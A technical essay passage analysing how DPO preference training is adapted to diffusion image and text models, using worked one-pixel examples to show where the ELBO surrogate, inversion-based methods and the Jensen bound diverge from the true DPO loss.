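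Diffusion-DPO therefore samples from $q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)$ instead, which only takes adding Gaussian noise to the image. The averaged log-ratio becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{0:T})}{q(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)}\right] = \mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0).$$

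These equalities are exact. The approximation lies entirely in the swap that precedes them, and no inequality justifies that swap.

### Four gaps

Each log-probability in the DPO margin equals an ELBO plus an ELBO gap. Write $G_\theta(x_0)$ for the policy's gap, $G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)$ for the reference model's gap and $\hat m_\theta$ for the surrogate margin. Then

$$m_\theta = \hat m_\theta + \big[G_\theta(x^w) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w)\big] - \big[G_\theta(x^l) - G_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l)\big].$$

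All four gaps are nonnegative, but two of them are subtracted. A large policy gap on the winner makes the surrogate margin too low, and a large policy gap on the loser makes it too high. So although every ELBO is a lower bound, the surrogate margin is neither a lower nor an upper bound on the true margin.

Even perfect sampling from the model's trajectory posterior would not recover the image log-ratio that DPO requires. Suppose the reference model has no variational gap, so that its trajectory posterior is $q$. Averaging the trajectory log-ratio over the model's own posterior then gives the image log-ratio plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0)\,\|\,q)$. Averaging it over the forward process instead gives the image log-ratio minus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p_\theta(x_{1:T}\mid x_0))$. The replacement therefore turns an overstatement of each image log-ratio into an understatement.

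Under ideal conditions, the swap is harmless at the start and end of training. With a perfect network and small steps, the reference model's reverse process is the forward process run backwards, and $G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is zero for every image. The policy starts as a copy of this model, so its gap is also zero. Because the gap cannot be negative, a small change to the parameters affects it only to second order, while it affects the log-ratio to first order. The first updates are therefore the same as in ordinary DPO.

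The surrogate margin is also correct at the intended end point of training. When the reward depends only on the finished image, the best policy keeps the reference model's routes to each image, which follow $q$, so it has no gap. Real reference models do have gaps, and then neither guarantee is exact. There is no guarantee for the other policies that training might visit or end at.

### A model with one pixel and one step

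A model small enough to solve by hand shows how inaccurate the surrogate can be. Each image is a single number $x_0$ with a single noisy version $x_1$, and the forward process is $q(x_1\mid x_0) = \mathcal{N}(0.707\,x_0,\,0.5)$, where 0.707 stands for $1/\sqrt2$. The model generates an image by drawing $x_1$ from a standard Gaussian and then $x_0$ from the decoder $\mathcal{N}(a x_1 + b,\,0.5)$. Its images follow $\mathcal{N}(b,\,a^2+0.5)$, so we can compare the surrogate with the exact likelihood.

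The reference model has $a = 0.707$ and $b = 0$. Its images are standard Gaussian, and by Bayes' rule, the noisy version of a given image $x_0$ has distribution $\mathcal{N}(0.707\,x_0,\,0.5)$. This is the same as the forward distribution $q$, so the reference gap is zero.

**In case 1, training changes only $b$.** The images now follow $\mathcal{N}(b,1)$, and the log-ratio of an image is $x_0^2/2 - (x_0-b)^2/2 = b x_0 - b^2/2$. The policy's posterior is $\mathcal{N}(0.707(x_0-b),\,0.5)$, which has the same variance as $q$ and a mean that differs by $0.707\,b$. The KL divergence between them is the squared difference of the means divided by twice the variance, which is $b^2/2$ for every image. The surrogate log-ratio is therefore $b x_0 - b^2$, which is too low by $b^2/2$ for both the winner and the loser, so the true and surrogate margins both equal $b(x^w - x^l)$. With $b = 0.6$, $x^w =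 2$ and $x^l = 0$, both margins are 1.2.

**Case 2: $a = 0$ and $b = 0.6$.** The decoder now ignores $x_1$, and the images follow $\mathcal{N}(0.6,\,0.5)$. Keep the winner at 2 and the loser at 0. The exact log-ratio of an image is

$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_0)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0)} = \tfrac12\log 2 - (x_0-0.6)^2 + \tfrac12 x_0^2,$$

which gives $0.347 - 1.96 + 2 = 0.387$ for the winner and $0.347 - 0.36 + 0 = -0.013$ for the loser. The true margin is +0.4 nats (units of natural logarithm).

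For the surrogate, the density of $x_1$ cancels and only the decoders remain. Both have variance 0.5, so each contributes minus the squared distance between $x_0$ and the decoder's mean. The policy's mean is always 0.6. The reference model's mean is $0.707\,x_1$, which under $q$ has average $x_0/2$ and variance 0.25. Hence

$$\mathrm{ELBO}_\theta(x_0) - \mathrm{ELBO}_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_0) = -(x_0-0.6)^2 + \tfrac14 x_0^2 + 0.25.$$

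The winner gets $-1.96 + 1 + 0.25 = -0.71$ and the loser gets $-0.36 + 0 + 0.25 = -0.11$. The surrogate margin is −0.6, which has the wrong sign.

| | Winner ($x_0=2$) | Loser ($x_0=0$) | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True log-ratio | 0.387 | −0.013 | 0.400 |
| Policy's ELBO gap | 1.097 | 0.097 | 1.000 |
| ELBO difference | −0.710 | −0.110 | −0.600 |

The gap is the KL divergence from $q$ to the policy's posterior. Since the policy ignores $x_1$, this posterior is a standard Gaussian for every image, and the divergence is $x_0^2/4 + 0.097$. It grows with the image's distance from zero, and nothing in the pair cancels that growth. If the labels were swapped, the true margin would be −0.4 and the surrogate margin +0.6.

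The trajectory margin, which the surrogate is supposed to approximate, is no better. With $x_1$ drawn from the policy's own posterior, the average log-ratios are 2.54 and 0.14, which gives a margin of 2.4. Replacing the reverse process with the forward process changes the error from +2 to −1.

Case 2 is an extreme change to the model. For smaller changes, the surrogate is close to the true margin. With $b$ kept at 0.6 and $a$ reduced from 0.707 to 0.6, the true margin is 1.070 and the surrogate is 1.056. The two values are 0.933 and 0.880 at $a = 0.5$, and 0.578 and 0.265 at $a = 0.25$. Halving the change in $a$ cuts the error to about a quarter, as expected for a second-order effect, and the surrogate has the wrong sign only below $a \approx 0.17$.

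The surrogate can also fail by giving two very different policies the same loss. Suppose the right policy for people's rewards has $a = 0.707$ and $b = 0.6$, so its surrogate margin is $0.6\,(x^w - x^l)$. The policy with $a = 2.12$ and $b = -0.6$ has the same surrogate margin for every possible pair, so the two policies have equal surrogate loss on any preference data. But the second policy's images follow $\mathcal{N}(-0.6,\,5)$, so the mean has moved in the wrong direction and the variance is five times too large. Fine-tuning from the reference model with a small learning rate is unlikely to reach this policy. Staying close to the reference model therefore matters more here than in ordinary DPO, where the loss would differ between the two policies.

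### The argument that the gaps cancel

Most papers that use the surrogate do not discuss the gaps. *LLaDA 1.5* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an argument for ignoring them. The paper applies DPO to LLaDA, a masked diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. The forward process replaces more and more words with a mask, and the reverse process fills them in again. Such a model has the same difficulty as an image model, since a text's probability is a sum over all the orders in which its words could have appeared. The paper replaces each of the four log-probabilities in the DPO loss with an ELBO, which gives the same surrogate margin as in Diffusion-DPO.

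Zhu and colleagues say earlier work has shown the gap to be negligible for a well-trained model in continuous time (infinitely many, infinitely small steps). They also argue that any remaining gap should shrink further because the DPO loss subtracts ELBOs from each other symmetrically and because the logistic function is smooth, but they state this in one sentence and do not prove it. The theorem in their paper bounds the error from estimating the ELBOs with few random samples, and it treats the ELBO version of the loss as the true loss.

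The subtraction can remove error in either of two ways. If training leaves an image's gap unchanged, $G_\theta - G_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is zero for that image. If training changes the gap by the same amount for winner and loser, the two brackets in the four-gap identity cancel, as they do in case 1. An unchanged gap is plausible early in training. An equal change is more plausible when winner and loser resemble each other, as two images for the same prompt often do, and least plausible when they differ in whatever the gap depends on. In case 2, the gap depends on the distance from zero, which is also what separates the winner from the loser.

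Smoothness helps less. The slope of the logistic loss never exceeds 1 in magnitude, so an error of $\delta$ in the margin changes the loss by at most $\beta|\delta|$. This bound is weak when $\beta$ is large, and it doesn't make $\delta$ small or correct its sign.

The claim that the gap is negligible depends mostly on the condition that the model is well trained. In continuous time, a masked diffusion model fills in words one at a time, in random order. If the network assigns a two-word text probability 0.16 when it fills in the first word first and 0.04 when it fills in the second word first, the gap is 0.223, as in the earlier example with two routes, even though the steps could not be any finer. The gap disappears only if the network gives the same probability in both orders. Pretraining pushes towards this consistency, because a network that has learned the true conditional probabilities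 is automatically consistent. The preference loss has no term that encourages consistency, and training can lower the loser's ELBO by widening the loser's gap instead of making the loser less probable.

For images too, small steps are generally necessary for a zero gap but not sufficient. Zhu and colleagues improved LLaDA on all the benchmarks they report using the surrogate loss, which is evidence that the loss is useful but not that its gaps cancel.

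### Storing the trajectories

A diffusion model generates an image through a series of noisy versions, and saving this trajectory avoids the posterior problem. The saved trajectory is an exact draw from the trajectory posterior of the model that made the image. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) bases its method, D3PO, on this. The model generates two images for a prompt, a person picks one, and training uses the two saved trajectories.

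Their main concern was memory. A sampling run usually has 20 to 50 steps, and they put the memory needed for the gradient of one step at about 6 gigabytes, even with LoRA, a technique that trains a small set of added weights in place of the full network. Backpropagating through a whole trajectory would take more than 100. So they treat denoising as a sequence of decisions, in the manner of reinforcement learning. The state consists of the prompt, the step number and the current noisy image, and the action is the choice of the next, less noisy image. In the notation used for Diffusion-DPO, the loss for one step is

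$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \beta\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right).$$

Every term is a Gaussian density that the model can compute exactly, and each step needs only its own gradient. This removes the approximation by $q$ but introduces two others.

The derivation assigns each action a value $Q^*$, the total reward expected after it, and solves for the best policy as $p_{\mathrm{ref}}\,e^{Q^*/\beta}$. This formula omits the normalizing constant. The constant would cancel in ordinary DPO, but here it depends on the state, and after the first step the two images are in different states even if they started from the same noise. This is the same problem as with $Z(x_T)$, except that it now occurs at every step.

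The other approximation concerns what people actually judge. They compare finished images, while the loss compares expected values partway through denoising. Yang and colleagues bound the resulting error in the preference probability. Suppose the final reward, seen from a given step, is normally distributed with variance $\sigma^2$, and let $\xi = e^{Q_{\max}-Q_{\min}}$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error is then below

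$$\frac{(\xi^2+1)(e^{\sigma^2}-1)}{16\,\xi\,\delta}.$$

If the values span one unit and $\delta = 0.05$, a variance of 0.01 gives a useful bound of 0.04. A variance of 0.1 gives 0.41, and a variance of 1 gives 6.6, which is no restriction because two probabilities can differ by at most 1. Much of the variance comes from the random steps still ahead, and a precise estimate of $Q^*$ does not remove that part, although Yang and colleagues argue that such an estimate would make the variance approach zero. With a memoryless sampler, the starting noise contains practically no information about the image, so early in denoising the variance is nearly as large as the variance of the reward itself.

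D3PO also needs images generated by the model being trained. The usual dataset for Diffusion-DPO, Pick-a-Pic v2, has about 850,000 usable pairs, but other models generated them and nobody kept the trajectories. Even for the model's own images, recorded trajectories go out of date as the policy changes. Yang and colleagues report that D3PO's results are comparable to those of methods with access to the true reward. A competing group later compared D3PO and Diffusion-DPO on the large image model SDXL, using PickScore, a model trained to predict human preferences. D3PO scored 0.223, the same as SDXL without preference training, while Diffusion-DPO scored 0.227. Differences in training data and budget could explain this gap just as well as the difference in losses.

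### Inversion-DPO

That comparison comes from *Inversion-DPO*, in which Li and colleagues recover an image's trajectory by running DDIM backwards. One step of this inversion is

$$x_t = \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\,x_{t-1} + \left(\sigma_t - \frac{\alpha_t}{\alpha_{t-1}}\,\sigma_{t-1}\right)\epsilon(x_{t-1},\,t-1).$$

An exact inversion would need the network's noise estimate at $x_t$, which is still unknown, so the formula uses the estimate at $x_{t-1}$ and relies on the two being close. They are when the steps are small. From the inverted trajectories, the derivation arrives at the loss

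$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\|\epsilon_\theta(x^w_t,t) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_t,t)\|^2 - \|\epsilon_\theta(x^l_t,t) - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_t,t)\|^2\Big]\right).$$

Diffusion-DPO's four terms have become two. According to Li and colleagues, the log-ratio is now free of approximation error.

There is reason for suspicion at once, because the expression that stands for an image's log-ratio is a sum of squares. It can never be negative, whereas true log-ratios must be negative for some images: a model cannot make every image more probable. The main text reaches the sum of squares with a proportionality sign, and it takes the supplement to see where it comes from. For one Gaussian step with variance $s_t^2$, the exact log-ratio is

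$$\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} = \frac{\|x_{t-1}-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2 - \|x_{t-1}-\mu_\theta\|^2}{2s_t^2},$$

and this can have either sign. The supplement then assumes that $x_{t-1}$ is a draw from the policy's own step, $\mathcal{N}(\mu_\theta, s_t^2 I)$, and averages over it. The result is $\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2/(2s_t^2)$.

The algebra is correct. The result is the KL divergence between the two models' steps, which should not be negative. But it averages over every step the policy might take next, while DPO needs the value for a trajectory that ends in one particular image. Averaging removes the part of the log-ratio that depends on $x_{t-1}$, which is needed to tell whether the image has become more or less probable.

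In Case 1, the policy's mean differs from the reference model's by $b$ for every $x_1$, so the sum of squares is $b^2$ for both the winner and the loser, and the estimated margin is zero. The true margin is 1.2 for $b = 0.6$ and −1.2 for $b = -0.6$. A perfect inversion would not correct this, because the estimated margin doesn't depend on the trajectory.

Letting the noise $s_t$ go to zero causes a further problem. The derivation keeps $s_t$ above zero, but the inverted trajectories require $s_t = 0$. As $s_t$ shrinks, the factor $1/(2s_t^2)$ grows without limit. The final loss stays finite only because the paper drops all coefficients, citing the simplified loss of the original DDPM work. The divergence comes from the term for changes in the trajectory leading to an image. When each image has only one trajectory, any change to it makes this term infinite, and the image's log-ratio, which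 DPO needs, becomes negligible by comparison.

The trajectories also don't match the supplement's assumption. Its calculation needs them to come from the policy, but Li and colleagues obtain them from the pretrained model, which is the reference. On the reference model's own deterministic path, $x_{t-1}$ lies at $\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}$, so the exact formula gives $-\|\mu_\theta-\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}\|^2/(2s_t^2)$, which is opposite in sign to the supplement's result. This sign fits Li and colleagues' verbal description of the method, which keeps the prediction close to the winner's noise and drives it away from the loser's. But the printed loss does the opposite, because it falls as the policy moves away from the reference model on the winner.

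With either sign, the printed loss has zero gradient at the start of training. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, so all the differences are zero, and the derivative of a square at zero is zero. Since the reported training improved the model, presumably either the code computes something else or something other than this loss first changes the weights.

The experiments therefore test a procedure that the derivation does not fully describe. With 80 inversion steps, Inversion-DPO brought SDXL to a PickScore of 0.232, compared with 0.227 for Diffusion-DPO, and an aesthetic score of 6.24, compared with 6.05. On the smaller Stable Diffusion 1.5, the two methods tied at a PickScore of 0.212. One ablation tests the use of $q$ more directly by keeping Diffusion-DPO's single random noise level but taking the noisy image from an inverted trajectory instead of the forward process. PickScore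 rose from 0.227 to 0.228 on SDXL and stayed at 0.212 on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with no error bars given. This ablation found no evidence that replacing the posterior with $q$ does serious damage.

The claim of faster convergence is based on the number of training steps. With 20 inversion steps, Inversion-DPO reached 0.2247 after 1,000 training steps, while Diffusion-DPO reached 0.2245 after 2,000, which is the basis for "over 2×". With 80 inversion steps, the claimed factor is over four. But inverting one pair takes 40 network evaluations at 20 inversion steps and 160 at 80, before any training on the result, while a complete training step of Diffusion-DPO takes four. Li and colleagues list the increase in training time from this extra inference as a limitation. Their baseline was also their own retraining of Diffusion-DPO, which did not reach the 0.227 they list for the method elsewhere.

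Their user study suggests the same weakness. Ten participants preferred Inversion-DPO to plain SDXL in 66.5% of comparisons and to Diffusion-DPO in 72.7%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, these figures imply that Diffusion-DPO would win only 43% of comparisons with SDXL, the model it was meant to improve, even though it had a higher PickScore than SDXL.

### DDIM-InPO

A second method based on inversion keeps the four terms and so avoids the sum of squares. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *InPO*, treat the diffusion model as a generator that gets from any noisy image to a clean one in a single jump. From $x_t$, the network's noise estimate yields an estimate of the clean image,

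$$\hat x_0 = \frac{x_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)}{\alpha_t}.$$

For a given training image and noise level, the method, called DDIM-InPO, uses DDIM inversion to find a noisy version from which this jump would land close to the image. The loss then has the same form as the Diffusion-DPO loss, except that it replaces the random noise $\epsilon$ with $\tau_t = (x_t - \alpha_t x_0)/\sigma_t$, the noise that separates the inverted $x_t$ from the image. Lu and colleagues therefore describe Diffusion-DPO as a rough version of their method that uses independent random noise for $\tau_t$.

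Their derivation restricts the KL penalty to the pair $(x_0, x_t)$ instead of the whole trajectory, and it has approximations of its own. One replaces the reference model's density for $x_t$ with the policy's, so that the log-ratio of $x_t$ drops out. When there is little noise, $x_t$ is almost the image itself, and its log-ratio is almost the whole of what DPO wants to know. Another treats the estimate $\hat x_0$ as equal to $x_0$. This one is awkward, because the definitions of $\tau_t$ and $\hat x_0$ imply

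$$\tau_t - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t,t) = \frac{\alpha_t}{\sigma_t}\,\big(\hat x_0^{\mathrm{ref}} - x_0\big).$$

At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, and the gradient is proportional to the difference between the image and where the jump lands. If the jump landed exactly on the image, as the derivation assumes, the gradient would be zero, so the loss can train the model only because the approximation is inexact.

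Inverted trajectories are also not obviously closer to the truth than those from $q$. If the reference model is perfect and its reverse process is random, $q$ is the exact trajectory posterior, and the deterministic path differs from it. In the one-pixel model, the reference process has the same standard Gaussian distribution at every noise level, so the probability-flow ODE doesn't move any point, and an image at 2 has its noisy version at 2. Under $q$, the noisy version has mean 1.41. In case 1, using the deterministic value in the decoder log-ratio gives a margin of 0.70, while $q$ gives the correct 1.2. In case 2, the true margin is +0.4, and the deterministic value gives −1.26, which is further off than the −0.6 from $q$.

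Lu and colleagues nevertheless report good results and, unlike the Inversion-DPO paper, report how much computing was used. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, their method took 400 training steps and 57.6 GPU hours, while Diffusion-DPO took 204.8 GPU hours, about 3.6 times as many. The medians below are PickScores for 3,200 test prompts, and are 100 times what they would be on the scale Li and colleagues used. The model scored 20.719 before preference training.

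| Method | Inversion steps | PickScore (median) | GPU hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diffusion-DPO | none | 21.274 | 204.8 |
| DDIM-InPO | 3 | 21.833 | 36 |
| DDIM-InPO | 5 | 21.845 | 43.2 |
| DDIM-InPO | 10 | 21.894 | 57.6 |
| DDIM-InPO | 30 | 21.957 | 136 |

On SDXL, a second preference model, HPS, gave higher scores to DDIM-InPO's images than to Diffusion-DPO's for 66% of the same prompts, but CLIP, which measures how well an image matches its prompt, did so for only 47%.

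Part of the advantage on Stable Diffusion 1.5 comes from initialization, since the DDIM-InPO runs in the table began from a model already fine-tuned on the winners. Starting from the base model instead lowered the PickScore to 21.763, still well above Diffusion-DPO. The accuracy of the inversion matters surprisingly little. Three inversion steps give only a crude trajectory, yet they achieve 0.56 of the 0.68 points that separate the best run from Diffusion-DPO. If a poor fit between $q$ and the true posterior were holding Diffusion-DPO back, a more exact trajectory should have helped more. Li and colleagues suggest another explanation in passing, which is that freshly drawn noise is a highly variable training target, while a target computed from the network's own predictions is steadier. On that account, inversion helps by making the gradient less noisy, and would do so even if $q$ were the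 right distribution.

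## Moving the average outside the logistic function

When the forward process replaces the trajectory posterior, computing the surrogate margin requires only noisy copies of the two images. However, the margin sums contributions from about 1,000 denoising steps, and each step takes four network evaluations, so a single pass over one pair takes about 4,000. Pretraining avoids this much computation by drawing one random noise level per image, which works because the pretraining loss is itself an average over noise levels. In DPO the average is inside the logistic function, so the same shortcut changes the loss.

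A sum over $T$ steps equals $T$ times the average over a uniformly random step. Let $u$ be the scaled margin at one such step,

$$u = \beta T\left(\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right]\right),$$

where the expectations run over $x_{t-1}$ given $x_t$ and the clean image. The value of $u$ varies with the noise level and with the noise added to the two images. Its average $\bar u$ over both is $\beta\hat m_\theta$, the surrogate margin times $\beta$, and the loss for the pair is $-\log\sigma(\bar u)$.

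Suppose there are only two noise levels, with $u = 2.5$ at one and $u = -1.5$ at the other. The average is 0.5, and the loss at that average is 0.474. A training step that draws one noise level at random gets a loss of either 0.079 or 1.701, which average 0.890. More training steps bring the estimate closer to 0.890 rather than 0.474, so the shortcut is biased and extra data does not remove the bias.

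The direction of the bias is always the same. The function $-\log\sigma$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality the average of the losses is never smaller than the loss at the average:

$$-\log\sigma(\bar u) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big].$$

A single random noise level gives a biased estimate of the left-hand side and an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side. Diffusion-DPO therefore uses the right-hand side as its loss.

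### The size of the slack

A second-order Taylor expansion around $\bar u$ shows roughly how far apart the two sides are:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] - \big(-\log\sigma(\bar u)\big) \approx \tfrac12\,\sigma(\bar u)\,\sigma(-\bar u)\,\mathrm{Var}(u).$$

In the example the variance is 4, and the formula gives a slack of 0.470, while the exact slack is 0.416. A lemma in *One step further with Monte-Carlo sampler to guide diffusion better* (2026), a paper on steering diffusion models during generation, gives a guaranteed upper bound. If a function's gradient has Lipschitz constant $L$ (the gradient changes at most $L$ times as fast as its input), the function's Jensen gap is at most $L/2$ times the variance. For the logistic loss $L$ is ¼, so the slack is at most $\mathrm{Var}(u)/8$, or 0.5 in the example.

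At the start of training $u$ is zero everywhere, so there is no slack. The slack grows as the policy moves away from the reference model, and the variance of $u$ grows with the square of the factor $\beta T$ it contains. With the multiplier of 2,500 used earlier, a standard deviation of only 0.001 in the difference of denoising errors gives $u$ a standard deviation of 2.5. The slack can then be as large as 0.78, which is more than the entire loss of an untrained policy (0.693).

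Slack would do little harm if it were the same for every policy, but it penalizes policies whose margins vary between noise levels. Suppose 62.2% of people prefer the winner, which is the share that a scaled margin of 0.5 predicts. Averaged over these labels, the original loss is lowest for any policy with $\bar u = 0.5$, including one with margins of 2.5 and −1.5 at two noise levels. The bound is lowest when $u$ is 0.5 at both levels. If the policy can only scale 2.5 and −1.5 by a common factor, the bound is lowest at about 0.14 and −0.09. The average margin is then 0.03, so the policy has learned almost nothing about the preference.

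The bound also depends on whether training adds independent noise to the winner and loser or the same noise to both. This choice does not affect $\bar u$, because the average of a difference does not depend on how its two terms vary together. But it changes $\mathrm{Var}(u)$, and therefore the objective as well as the amount of randomness in training.

### What the inequality bounds

In the appendix of *Linear-DPO*, Li and colleagues start from the loss with $q$ already in it,

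$$L(\theta) = -\log\sigma\left(\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x^l_{t-1}\mid x^l_t)}\right]\right).$$

They first replace the sum by $T$ times an average over a random $t$. The term for step $t$ involves only $x_{t-1}$ and $x_t$, so the rest of the trajectory drops out. The remaining two variables come from $q$ in a convenient order: first $x_t$, by adding noise to the clean image in one go, and then $x_{t-1}$ from $q(x_{t-1}\mid x_t,x_0)$, a Gaussian with a known mean and variance. All of this is exact. Jensen's inequality then moves the averages over $t$ and $x_t$ out of the logistic function, and the average over $x_{t-1}$ stays inside:

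$$L(\theta) \;\le\; -\,\mathbb{E}_{t,\,x_t^w,\,x_t^l}\big[\log\sigma(u)\big].$$

The inner average can stay because it has a closed form, and keeping it there makes the bound tighter at no cost. Li and colleagues use the identity $\mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = -D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\|p) + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q]$. The last term is the same for policy and reference model, so it cancels, which leaves

$$u = -\beta T\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^w\|p_\theta^w) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^w\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}^w) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^l\|p_\theta^l) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q^l\|p_{\mathrm{ref}}^l)\Big].$$

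Here $q^w$ is short for $q(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t,x^w_0)$, $p_\theta^w$ for $p_\theta(x^w_{t-1}\mid x^w_t)$, and so on. (The paper prints this line with the signs of the two reference terms reversed, but its later formulas have them right.)

So the inequality bounds the surrogate loss $-\log\sigma(\beta\hat m_\theta)$ but not the DPO loss $-\log\sigma(\beta m_\theta)$, because the surrogate margin can be larger than the true one. In case 2 of the one-pixel model with the labels swapped, the true margin is −0.4 and the surrogate margin is +0.6. At $\beta = 1$, the DPO loss is 0.913 and the surrogate loss is 0.437. The variance of $u$ over the noise is 1.25, so the Jensen step adds at most 0.156. The claimed upper bound is therefore at most 0.594, which is less than the DPO loss of 0.913.

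*Direct Unlearning Optimization for Robust and Safe Text-to-Image Models* (2024), a paper on removing unsafe content from image generators, derives Diffusion-DPO in an appendix by applying Jensen's inequality first, while the average still runs over the model's own trajectory posterior. This gives a valid upper bound on the trajectory loss. But the bound still contains the trajectory posterior, so the next line replaces it with $q$, using an "≈" sign. The loss used in training is therefore an approximation to an upper bound, and it can be higher or lower than the trajectory loss.

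The same example shows how large the error behind the "≈" can be. With the labels swapped, the trajectory margin is −2.4 and the trajectory loss is 2.487. The bound is at least that large before the substitution and at most 0.594 after it, so it no longer bounds the trajectory loss. Even without the substitution, the result would not bound the DPO loss for images, only the trajectory loss, whose margin contains the change-of-route term. *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions the two operations together as the way to the final loss, but only moving the average is an inequality, and it gives no guarantee about the substitution.

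### A different weight for each noise level

The Jensen step also changes what each training step teaches the model. The slope of the logistic loss at $u$ is $-\sigma(-u)$, so the two gradients are

$$\nabla\big[-\log\sigma(\bar u)\big] = -\sigma(-\bar u)\,\mathbb{E}[\nabla u], \qquad \nabla\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(u)\big] = -\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(-u)\,\nabla u\big].$$

With the average inside the logistic function, a pair has the same weight at every noise level, which in the example is $\sigma(-0.5) = 0.378$. With the average outside, the weight varies by noise level. It is 0.076 where $u$ is 2.5 and 0.818 where $u$ is −1.5, so the noise level at which the model still ranks the pair wrongly counts almost eleven times as much as the other. This weight multiplies the fixed timestep weight from the noise schedule, but it depends on the pair, the noise draw and the state of training, so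 nobody chooses it or can read it from the configuration.

This can be an advantage. Suppose $u$ is 10 at one noise level and −5 at another. The average is 2.5, so with the average inside the logistic function, both levels get a weight of 0.076. The pair counts as learned, although the policy has moved in the wrong direction at the second level. The bound gives that level a weight of 0.993. It gives practically no weight to the level where $u$ is 10, so training does little to push $u$ to extremes at a single noise level.

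The weight is also volatile, which Li and colleagues attribute to the multiplier of 2,500, far larger than is common in language models. If the difference in denoising errors moves from 0.001 in the wrong direction to 0.001 in the right one, the weight drops from 0.924 to 0.076. They say existing methods need learning rates around $10^{-8}$ and gradient clipping to remain stable. Linear-DPO removes the multiplier from the front of the gradient and replaces the logistic weight with a straight line, $0.5 - 0.2u$, clipped between a small positive constant and 1. Margins of 2.5 and −1.5 then get weights of the small constant and 0.8, so badly ranked noise levels still receive more weight.

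### One label for every noise level

The right-hand side of Jensen's inequality has the form of a separate Bradley-Terry loss at each noise level. Read this way, it assumes that a person's choice between two finished images also holds at every stage of denoising. Liu and colleagues call this a key limitation of the early methods, because different stages of generation shape different aspects of the image. *Diffusion Model as a Noise-Aware Latent Reward Model for Step-Level Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same criticism of Diffusion-DPO and D3PO, which both apply the final label to all denoising steps.

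The derivation does not strictly need this assumption. Jensen's inequality holds whatever people would think of the noisy images, and a policy that makes the bound small also makes the surrogate loss small. The assumption matters because the bound is not tight. When no policy can rank every pair correctly at every noise level, minimizing the bound can lead to a different policy than minimizing the surrogate loss, because the bound rewards agreement with the label at each level.

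How often the label is right for the noisy images depends on the noise level and on what the label is based on. Suppose people prefer the brighter of two pixels, each drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, and the forward process has $\alpha_t^2 + \sigma_t^2 = 1$. With independent noise at $\alpha_t = 0.5$, the brighter pixel stays brighter in 67% of cases. At $\alpha_t = 0.1$ this falls to 53%, hardly better than chance. The pixel that looks brighter under noise also has the brighter expected result, so in the remaining cases the label contradicts the best available forecast. If people instead compare patches of 4,096 equally bright pixels, the order survives in 95% of cases at $\alpha_t = 0.1$. A label based on an image's composition can therefore hold through most of the process, while one based on fine detail provides little information about the early denoising steps.

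Experiments in *Refining Alignment Framework for Diffusion Models with Intermediate-Step Preference Ranking* (2025) also support the objection. The paper compares the order of pairs of noisy images with the order of the images that come out of denoising, and finds that they sometimes conflict. It raises a separate problem with the last denoising steps. When little noise remains, the noisy winner is nearly the finished winner, so the label describes it correctly. But the last steps only settle details, and if people chose the winner for its layout, the label contains no information about whether those steps were good. Someone might prefer a well-composed image despite its muddy textures, and training at low noise levels then teaches the model to reproduce those textures.

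If the label errors are unsystematic, they should largely cancel over many pairs, leaving a weaker signal that still points in the right direction. Systematic errors do not cancel, and the weighting described above makes them worse. When the label is wrong at some noise level, a good model keeps ranking the pair against the label there, so that noise level keeps a high weight. If the average were inside the logistic function, good margins at other noise levels could compensate for the bad one.

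One remedy is to collect a separate judgment for each step. In step-by-step preference optimization (SPO), which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2024, the model starts from one noisy image and produces several candidates for the next, slightly less noisy image. A preference model trained on noisy images then picks the best and worst candidates. Because the candidates share a starting point, SPO compares two steps, whereas Diffusion-DPO compares two images with separate histories. The paper on intermediate-step ranking also compares next steps from a shared noisy image. The drawback is that a second model has to judge images people can hardly make out.

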